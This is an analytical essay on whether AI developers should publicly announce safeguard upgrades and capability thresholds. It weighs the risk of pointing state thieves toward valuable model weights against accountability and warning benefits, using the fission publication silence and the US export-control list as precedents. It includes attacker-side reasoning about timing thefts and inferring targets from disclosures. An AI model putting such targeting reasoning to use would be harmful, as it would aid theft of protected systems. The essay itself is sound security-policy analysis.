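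Announcing an upgrade in advance could give an attacker a deadline. Suppose a well-prepared theft would succeed 40% of the time under the old controls and 20% under the new ones, while a rushed attempt before the upgrade would succeed 25% of the time. An attacker who does not know about the upgrade takes time to prepare, faces the new controls and has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who has been warned acts before the upgrade and has a 25% chance, so in this example the warning helps the attacker despite the poorer preparation.

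That reasoning assumes the model worth stealing already exists. If it doesn't, a rushed attempt can only get the current model. Say that model is worth 1 to the attacker and the next one will be worth 10. Hurrying then yields 0.25 on average, while waiting yields 2.0 despite the stronger controls, so the attacker waits. Anthropic gave its notice in roughly this situation. It considered 3.7 Sonnet well below the threshold, and it had the new safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4.

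The notice may have carried a small risk. Opus 4 came out only three months later, so Anthropic may already have been training it, and a thief could have taken a partly trained copy. An attacker could also have used the time to get into the network before the controls tightened. That would have helped less than it seems, because some of the new controls, such as limits on outbound data, also slow down theft of the weights by intruders who are already inside.

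OpenAI's statement about Astra in August 2026 created more of a real deadline for attackers, because the model already existed and OpenAI was still building stronger protections for it. An attacker already inside the company's network had good reason to act that month.

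## Two historical precedents: wartime silence on fission and export-control lists

The argument against announcing stronger safeguards rests on the assumption that a developer reveals less by keeping quiet. The best-known counterexample comes from the Second World War, when American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission (the splitting of atomic nuclei) and a Soviet physicist inferred from their silence that they were building a bomb. In a later case, the American government tried to protect technologies by publishing a list of those it most wanted to keep from the Soviet Union, although such a list would seem useful to spies.

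### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, traces the silence to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. Szilard had worried since 1933 about chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The discovery of fission in December 1938 made one look possible if each split released enough neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to keep such results to themselves. Joliot's team heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

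At the end of March Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Several leading physicists agreed, some reluctantly. Joliot's team refused, partly because something they had read led them to believe, wrongly, that an American laboratory had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. That paper prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

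When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their fission papers, but Americans kept publishing theirs. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material, without seeing its connection to a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let the harmless ones through and held back the rest. Within a few weeks the physicists had, without the government, gained control of everything American journals printed on fission.

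### What Flyorov inferred in 1942

Georgy Flyorov had a personal reason to notice the silence, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and foreign colleagues would normally have responded to such a result. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific director, reportedly said that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. This account is third-hand, because Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, takes the quotation from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

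By 1942 Flyorov was a senior lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb. In 1943, after Soviet intelligence confirmed that the Western project existed, the army recalled him from the front.

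It was a good inference. The war had taken many physicists away from their usual research, which could explain some of the missing papers, but it was a poor explanation for why nearly everyone had stopped publishing on what had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics two years earlier.

Soviet intelligence had sources other than the journals, though. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that, shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, these sources reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. Moscow had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and the reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. According to an archivist's note in the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, "prodded by his own scientists" and by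 intelligence reports.

The popular story, in which a lieutenant noticed missing papers and alerted Stalin, therefore overstates the effect of the silence. Flyorov's letter may still have helped, perhaps by making the spies' reports more believable to officials who had thought a bomb impossible. Nobody can now separate the letter's influence from that of the reports, and together they produced only a modest effort at first. In September 1944 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support.

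### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the US Defense Department to list technologies that would significantly advance the military systems of countries subject to American export controls. The department drew up the first Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) in 1980 and revised it every year. Most of it concerned know-how, because a 1976 Pentagon study had concluded that losing design and manufacturing knowledge did more harm than losing finished products. It also covered the equipment and materials needed to apply that knowledge, and goods that would reveal it to anyone who took them apart. By 1983 the list had 18 chapters and 460 subdivisions. Three more volumes explained why each technology mattered, which countries already had it and how it might leak.

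At first all of this was secret. On 15 November 1984 the department released the list. Halloran (1984), in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, reported the department's reasons: secrecy had made the list less useful and had caused "unjustified fears" in universities about how much it covered, while publication would help people who wanted to voluntarily keep critical technology from the Soviet bloc. The published version included semiconductors, undersea systems and artificial intelligence. It omitted cryptography, nuclear power and the military rationale for every item.

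The obvious complaint about an export-control list is that it helps foreign spies decide what to steal. In 2007 an American defence official said this of a list of goods that would need a licence for export to China, calling it "in essence a target list" for China's civilian intelligence service (Washington Times, 2007). Critics of another list, the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL), more often complained that it was too long and too vague. If they were right, it was also of little use to spies, who learn almost nothing from being told that semiconductor technology is important.

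Some later entries were much more specific. DeYoung (2002), in *Proposed Security Controls on Defense Research White Paper*, describes one on software that recognises military targets automatically. A spy could do more with this entry than with a chapter heading, because it described the technology, its uses and its importance over two pages and named American organisations working on it, including Boeing, Raytheon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

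### How Soviet agencies decided what to collect

The Soviet Union kept its own list of the Western technology it wanted. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes it in detail. The CIA directed that study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). Design bureaus in 12 industries sent requests for Western hardware and documents to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which oversaw Soviet weapons production. The VPK turned the requests into formal requirements, set aside money for them and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, with a budget of roughly half a billion roubles.

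The Soviet requirements were far more precise than anything in the published American list. One was for technical documents on particular models of IBM's 370 computer, with operating-system data no older than 1974. Another was for an American torpedo, with more than 1.25 million roubles set aside for it. Most requirements named the firms that had the item, and some named individuals. Among the 100 largest American defence contractors, the Soviets named General Electric most often, followed by Boeing and Lockheed.

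The requests came from engineers who knew what their own projects lacked. The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985) described the Soviet Union as working from a checklist of Western technology, and this was the VPK's list.

The Farewell documents also describe this system. They came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who spied for France in the early 1980s under the codename Farewell. He handed over hundreds of classified documents on how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, according to a bibliography from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. So the Soviet effort was already large and well organised while the American list was still secret.

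No public evidence shows that Soviet agencies used the American list, but the available evidence could hardly have shown it, because Vetrov's documents and the requirements described in the 1985 study predate the list's publication in November 1984. Soviet agencies might have obtained a secret copy earlier, since about 80 companies had reviewed the list and the Soviets were collecting roughly 10,000 classified Western technology documents a year. However, that harm would have come from drawing up the list, not from publishing it.

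Soviet agencies used other public sources. About 90% of the documents they collected were unclassified, and the VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences where specific data might be found. Agencies that followed conferences this closely would presumably have read a list published by the Pentagon. It is much less clear whether the list would have changed what they asked for.

A close match between the two lists wouldn't settle the matter either. A technology could be added to the MCTL because the CIA expected the Soviets to go after it, and the 1985 study recommended using the VPK's requirements to define critical technologies better. So the Americans were at least partly copying from the Soviet list. DeYoung notes that American counterintelligence officers later sorted their reports of foreign interest by MCTL category. Foreign collection would therefore have seemed to follow the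 list even if no foreign agency had read it.

### Whether the silence and the list were worth it

In both cases the Soviet state had its own sources and probably learned little new. Flyorov learned something from the silence over fission, but the intelligence service already had reports from abroad. The VPK had thousands of detailed requirements before the Pentagon published anything.

It is less clear whether either act changed how hard the Soviets tried. Flyorov's letter may have brought the bomb programme forward a little. A rise in Soviet collection after 1984 would not by itself show that the MCTL had an effect, because the number of requirements was already growing by about 15% a year. A shift towards items that only the American list had drawn attention to would be better evidence, but finding one would require the VPK's later records.

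The silence over fission helped mainly against Germany. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, working at Columbia University, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they can sustain a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but eventually agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him too. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Germany had had its own nuclear research since 1939, so the figure for carbon would have helped it far more than learning that Americans were interested in fission.

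Publication could also alert governments. Joliot's paper of April 1939 helped to start official research in at least two countries, whereas the later silence at worst sped up one programme that spies had already encouraged. This comparison seems to strengthen Szilard's case for withholding results.

The benefit of the MCTL is doubtful. The 1985 study reported that the Soviets fully or partly met only about a third of their requirements each year, and took this as a sign that export controls and other security measures were working. But that result dates from the years when the list was secret, and it doesn't show how much the list contributed. *Defense Technologies* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the MCTL and a companion list rarely informed decisions on export controls. GAO later found that the MCTL was out of date and that updates had stopped. Because officials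 seldom used the list, it can't have protected much, even if publishing it did no harm.

### When an AI company goes quiet

Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers only because American physicists had published so many before. Likewise, what an attacker can infer from an AI developer's silence depends on the developer's past habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes a safeguard level for 95% of its ordinary models but withholds it for 60% of the models that a state would badly want. A missing level is then 12 times as likely for a valuable model as for an ordinary one. An attacker who had put the chance that the model was valuable at 10% would raise it to about 57%. In the earlier example, which also started at 10%, an announcement raised it only to 25%.

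If the developer had never published safeguard levels for any model, the missing level would tell the attacker nothing.

Anthropic gave a safeguard level for each of its releases from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6. If it had left the level out for the next flagship, anyone comparing the system cards would have noticed. Readers can also notice missing detail, as when Anthropic described its controls on the weights at length for Opus 4 but said very little about them for Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker might infer that the newer model was more sensitive, although Anthropic's own announcement made the model's value plain anyway.

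A developer that wants to say less would do better to stop publishing the information for all its models at once (called pooling in signalling games), before it has anything special to hide. Outsiders would still see that the policy had changed and might wonder why. Telling a government in confidence would leave the same gap in the public record.

Silence is safer for an unreleased model. Outsiders don't expect a report on a model they haven't heard of, so they can't notice that one is missing. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about a month before the leak without departing from any pattern outsiders could see. This would be different if the company had promised reports on internal models by fixed dates, because a missed date would be as visible as a gap in a journal.

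Withholding a threshold announcement also protects less than withholding the fission papers did. The figure for carbon was itself the secret, so anyone who read it in a journal would have had it, but someone who reads that a model has dangerous capabilities still has to steal the weights. Withholding the announcement is easier to arrange, however. Szilard needed rival laboratories to keep quiet because any of them could publish the same fact about nature. An AI company can keep its own model's abilities secret even if its competitors publish theirs, although others may be able to guess at them from those results.

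The case for announcing AI safeguards is weaker than the case for publishing export-control lists. Exporters can't follow a list they aren't allowed to see, so the Pentagon had a practical reason to publish. An AI developer can better protect its model's weights without telling the public, and can privately tell the cloud companies that host them.

The lack of evidence that the Soviets used the MCTL also offers only slight reassurance about threshold announcements. By 2002 the MCTL process had identified 656 critical technologies, too many to point a thief towards any one of them, while a threshold announcement usually names one model at one company. The way the Soviets chose their targets probably does apply to AI. A state with capable AI researchers can ask them which American models they need, much as the VPK asked its design bureaus, though those researchers will know less about unreleased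 models.

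## What public threshold announcements achieve

Premise 4 of the argument against threshold announcements is a comparison between the harm from disclosure and the benefit to the public. In the first invented example, an announcement raised the probability of theft from 2% to 3%, so it was worth making only if its benefits exceeded 1% of the loss from a theft. Nobody can reliably quantify those benefits, but each one goes to particular people and depends on only part of an announcement. For example, a hospital's security team can use a warning that AI models have become much better at breaking into computers, even if the team doesn't know which model is best at it.

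### Holding a developer to its own policy

Critics can accuse a developer of breaking a promise only if they know what it promised. Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders could see that on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it changed which thieves the standard had to stop, which it called a minor revision. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public change log that the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

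Anthropic used "sophisticated" to mean only that an insider had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. An employee could therefore count as sophisticated without hacking skills. Anthropic did not say how many employees had such access, so outsiders couldn't tell how minor the revision was. The timing raises the suspicion that the company could not meet the requirement as originally worded, in which case its own rules would have required interim measures or restrictions on the model. The company might also have noticed, while preparing the launch, that the old wording required more than it had intended.

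A longer dispute followed on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum he runs, argued in four steps:

1. ASL-3 security has to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic made no exception for teams at its own cloud providers.
2. Customers can use Claude through many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, so copies of the weights must be there.
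3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He did not think this especially reckless, and he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. He objected instead that Anthropic had promised more than it was delivering.

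Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later pointed to the revision of 14 May. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the revision put this kind of theft outside the standard, because he read "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

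Habryka thought that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would take "insider" to include another company's staff. If it did include them, he estimated, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition covered people with access to the machines, whether or not they were authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky eventually said that he considered cloud staff with physical access but no authorisation to be within the standard's scope, and that Anthropic seemed to him well protected against them. Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic was.

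Habryka needed three public facts to make his case: the exact wording of the standard, the news that it applied to Claude, and the places where customers could use Claude. He didn't need Anthropic's description of its controls. But outsiders couldn't check his accusation because they didn't know how the cloud companies secure their data centres, and Habryka accepted that publishing such details can help attackers.

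Karnofsky wrote that the dispute added to his doubts about putting so much specific detail in the policy, and developers that expect critics to test every phrase have a reason to write more vaguely.

The public learns of some failures only if the developer reports them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either fact themselves.

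*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Its authors argued that more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust, and they listed safety and security practices among the things the public knows too little about. They also recommended outside evaluations and whistleblower protection, which can reveal what a company doesn't publish. These arguments support openness about a developer's practices in general, which is easier to justify than naming the model that most needs protection.

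### What other companies learned

Anthropic says its policy influenced the rest of the industry. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy. It also wrote that some companies had built classifiers against bioweapons misuse much like its own, and that the same principles had informed early AI laws. This is the company's own account, and other developers facing the same risks might have written similar policies anyway. Even if the account is right, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were responding to the original policy, long before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

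Companies can also learn about security controls without knowing which model they protect. In October 2024, seven months before it applied ASL-3 to any model, Anthropic published the controls it was planning. They included decoy files of fake weights, sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices, and several levels of clearance for staff. Anthropic hoped the plans would help organisations working on similar systems, and said it had kept the description general to avoid weakening its defences. The plan already included several of the controls Anthropic described in May 2025, such as physical security keys and a second person's approval, but not the cap on outbound data.

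One benefit does depend on announcing that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence behind such announcements to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admitted in 2026 that this had mostly not happened, because it was often hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

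Claims about hacking are easier to check, since the people who maintain a program can confirm that a flaw is real. The announcements about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra may therefore have persuaded more people than the ASL-3 announcement did.

### Warning governments and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. A warning is useful if defenders don't already know about the danger, if an effective remedy exists, and if the remedy is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet the last two conditions, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Some viruses don't meet them, because they are very difficult to vaccinate against.

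A warning about a model that finds software flaws should therefore help the public more than a warning about one that might help make biological weapons. A bank that read about Mythos Preview in April 2026 could install updates faster and replace old programs that no longer receive them. It probably had some months to do this before similar models became common. Most people who read the ASL-3 announcement could do very little to protect themselves.

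Private briefings can achieve some of what public announcements do. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They thought selective sharing was most promising when officials have already identified a weakness and know who owns it. A flaw in a particular program fits this description. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic could tell a program's maintainers about a flaw so they could fix it before the public learned of it.

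Briefings work less well for a general warning, because whoever gives them has to know who needs to be there. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and according to Shapiro and Siegel, officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out. American power companies got serious about stockpiling spare parts for critical substations only after many published articles drew attention to the problem. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 homeland security officials, one local planner said that often being unable to get sensitive information "hinders my planning".

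These examples come from American counterterrorism in the 2000s, and Shapiro and Siegel chose them to argue for more openness, so they don't show how often briefings fail. But an AI developer has much the same problem. Anthropic had announced about 200 Glasswing partners by June 2026, and most hospitals, water companies and town councils were presumably not among them.

To prepare, such organisations need to know what kind of ability is coming and roughly when attackers might have it. They don't need the model's name, although an anonymous warning would be easier to ignore. The model's customers need the name because stronger safeguards can block legitimate requests, and a company that builds a product on the model has to plan for that.

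### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security experts have long objected to secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of its design. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a stolen key much more easily than a whole cipher system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea by saying that "the enemy knows the system being used."

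In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) object to relying on secrecy for security, though they concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. Developers who rely on secrecy may feel safer than they are, and outsiders can't find and report mistakes in a design they have never seen. Hall and colleagues don't conclude that developers should publish every detail, and they cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

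Anthropic's cap on outbound data fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, since it slows a thief who knows about it as much as one who doesn't. Decoy weights fit it less well, because a thief who knows which files are fake can ignore them.

The argument against threshold announcements, however, is mainly that they reveal which model is valuable. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to publish the design of a security system, but not to reveal which protected item is valuable. An army can publish the design of its cipher, for example, without announcing which telegram contains the date of an invasion.

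A developer could extend the principle by designing its security for an attacker who already knows which model is the most valuable, which would be prudent because such information leaks. But until somebody can protect weights against the most capable states, keeping those states unsure which model to target might prevent some thefts. If the developer treats this secrecy as one protection among many, it isn't the kind that Hall and colleagues criticise most.

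### Which parts of an announcement help whom

Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the legal scholar Swire compared open-source software with military defences. He argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who hear of them can fix them. But an army is unlikely to publish the location of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about them. Disclosure therefore improves security most when attackers learn little from it and outsiders can help strengthen the defence.

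Shapiro and Siegel also distinguish between general and target-specific information. General information, such as the average load on power lines, can help anyone who analyses it find previously unknown weaknesses. Target-specific information reveals weaknesses the defender already knows about. Threshold announcements contain both kinds.

| Part of the announcement | Who can use it | What a state attacker may learn |
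|---|---|---|
| Kind of dangerous ability | Defenders, governments, other developers | That a model worth stealing exists |
| Model's name | Customers, critics checking a promise | Which model to look for |
| Wording of the security standard | Critics, other developers | Whether the developer claims to stop states |
| General description of controls | Other developers, security experts | Little that a skilled intruder wouldn't expect |
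| Unfinished controls | Critics pressing for faster work | Where the defences are weak, and for how long |

By Swire's reasoning, developers have the strongest case for publishing a general description of their controls and the weakest case for naming a model whose protections are unfinished, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Outsiders could do little to help build the missing protections, and an attacker may well have learned something from the announcement. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication is most useful to attackers who are capable enough to apply the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Here, that would be an intelligence service that can break into an AI company but has no good source inside it.

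Shapiro and Siegel offer a reason to publish even known weaknesses. The owner of a chemical plant pays for repairs after an attack but not for all the harm to the neighbours, so owners tend to spend too little on protection. An AI developer is in a similar position, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

Regulators working in private may not correct this. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its security rules for power plants after the attacks of September 2001, it left out certain weapons described as threats in intelligence assessments. According to Shapiro and Siegel, it did so because the industry thought defending against them would be too expensive. Published reports by Congress's auditors later played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Public criticism might likewise make an AI company with weak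 protection spend more on it.

Until the company closes the gap, though, an attacker can use it. Security researchers commonly deal with this problem by reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, then publishing it after allowing time for a repair. Hall and colleagues call this coordinated disclosure.

### Announcements as marketing

A company that says its model needs unusually strong safeguards also tells customers and investors that the model is unusually powerful. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round and had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. Such large financial stakes give the company a motive to exaggerate, but they are not evidence that it did.

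People disagreed about such warnings long before ASL-3. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the weights of its larger GPT-2 models, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, objected that such models were not dangerous, though he later said that they were and that this was a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. They stole nothing, but OpenAI's warning did lead them to reproduce the model it was holding back.

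If developers exaggerate, both attackers and the public learn less from their announcements. Suppose a developer announces stronger safeguards for 90% of the models that matter to an attacker and 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, compared with 3 in the earlier example, so an announcement would do little to help a thief choose a target or to warn anyone.

An announcement can be good publicity and still be true. Mythos Preview found real flaws that the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had to repair. Strong safeguards also slow the companies' own work, as when OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks.

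Publishing a promise does not ensure that a company will keep it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Attackers learn less from such tentative wording, but it also makes it harder to hold the developer to its promises.

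A developer can also change its promise. GovAI explains that Anthropic's old policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, moving away from hard commitments towards public goals that it calls "nonbinding" and says it will openly grade itself on. Publishing the old policy didn't prevent this change, but anyone can see what Anthropic gave up because both versions are public.

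## Quieter alternatives and what each gives up

Someone who thinks public announcements do a lot of good can still accept premise 4 if the developer could do the same good more quietly. Developers, governments and researchers have tried or proposed at least six ways to do this. Some would keep down $q$, the probability of a serious attempt, by hiding which model is valuable. Others would hide only how the developer protects the model, which keeps down $s$, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

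### The same protection for every model

A developer could bring all its systems up to one high standard before it trains the model that needs that standard. No upgrade would then coincide with a valuable model, so the developer would have nothing to announce about any particular model. This is a form of pooling, and the developer can do it openly.

In the earlier example with two models, hardening the valuable one and announcing it left an expected loss of 3.0 when the thief was guessing. Fully hardening both reduces the loss to 1.8, and the developer can announce that freely because it doesn't reveal which model is valuable. But hardening only the valuable model in secret reduces the loss to 2.0 for half the effort. Hardening the second model as well makes sense mainly if the developer doubts that it can keep a selective upgrade secret, or wants to talk about its security in public.

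Putting everything under strict controls slows research, because people have to wait for approvals and can't install whatever software they like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls slow the work they cover by 10%, and that the most sensitive model accounts for a fifth of the company's research. Protecting that model alone would reduce the company's output by 2%, while protecting everything would reduce it by 10%. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much as the models it covered, which is a lot for a small model that can't do much harm.

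A developer also can't apply a standard everywhere unless it is practical everywhere. Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but it warned in February 2026 that it might not be able to do the same for higher levels. Protection against the most capable states might require isolated machines that very few people can reach. A developer can't run a popular product that way, so it would have to reserve such protection for a few models, as Anthropic did with its restricted clusters. An intruder who found out which models were in the clusters would then know which ones the developer considered most important to protect.

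Anthropic has moved part of the way towards company-wide security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals introduced in 2026, treats preventing theft as a priority for the whole company and says that many of its goals need large efforts across departments. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security, and Anthropic reported in April that it had done so. Another was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Neither goal refers to a particular model, so outsiders can follow the company's progress without learning which model to steal. The drawback is that the goals are nonbinding, although GovAI notes that Anthropic says falling short would reflect poorly on it.

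Anthropic still treats some models differently. The contents page of its February 2026 *Risk Report* lists separate ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), some of the company's defences against distillation covered only Claude Fable 5. In one of them, a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases the text that Fable 5 writes between its actions, which makes the text less useful for training an imitator. Anthropic called these defences "not yet highly robust". A distiller who read this would know which model Anthropic most wanted to keep from imitators, and that the others lacked the same defences. Protecting every model the same way would have avoided revealing either fact.

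If every model had the same protection, the public could no longer treat the safeguard level as a warning. Readers would have to compare test results instead, and an attacker could do that too. Uniform protection therefore gives attackers less information only if the developer is also careful about what else it publishes.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

If a developer publishes a safety report every June, nobody can infer from a report in June that something happened in May. Anthropic took a step in this direction with its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each report covers all the models the company has released, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe the threats it considered, its test results,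 and its protections and how well they work. It also has to discuss whether it has crossed any threshold, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, each Risk Report would cover roughly two to four releases, so the report's date would reveal little about any one of them.

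However, the policy contains exceptions that bring back the threshold announcement. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. An attacker who saw an unscheduled analysis of an internal model could infer that Anthropic had made such a determination within the past month. The likelihood ratio for such a publication would be high because the company has little reason to publish one for an ordinary model.

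A report's contents can also reveal how valuable a model is, whenever the report is published. Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. It disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi pointed out that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He thought the company might be holding Model 2 back because it was specialised for internal tasks, or because it was too capable or dangerous to release.

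The score would be highly relevant to a state that was saving its one good attempt at theft for a model able to automate AI research. It ranks the models by the ability that Aschenbrenner thought most worth stealing, and the top model is one that outsiders can't test. The score doesn't show, however, that Model 2 can replace a research team.

Scheduled disclosure works better for problems the developer has already fixed. The same report revealed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. By August, outsiders could no longer exploit the gap, but critics could still ask how it had lasted eleven months.

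The delay is a bigger problem for warnings. If Anthropic discovered a new ability the day after a report's coverage date, and neither exception applied, it could have up to seven months before it had to describe the discovery, because the current report would come out within 30 days and the next one six months later. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a bank that relied on scheduled reports might hear about a dangerous ability only after several companies had it.

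A stricter schedule, with fixed dates and no exceptions, would hide more from attackers. But it would also make the worst delays normal for the models the public most needs to know about.

### Confidential notice to the government

A developer could tell officials that a model is dangerous and leave them to decide who else needs to know. The United States set up a voluntary arrangement of this kind in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register). The order directs several agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

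A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders, and it rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

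If the process works as designed, an attacker learns nothing, because both the test and its results are classified. The process also keeps some of the benefits of a public warning. Under the order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers who hold their own briefings tend to miss organisations such as hospitals and utilities. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs.

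The public gives up most of its ability to check what happens. Agencies finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Classifying the test has an obvious security purpose, but if the rules of the process are also secret, nobody outside can tell whether a company followed them.

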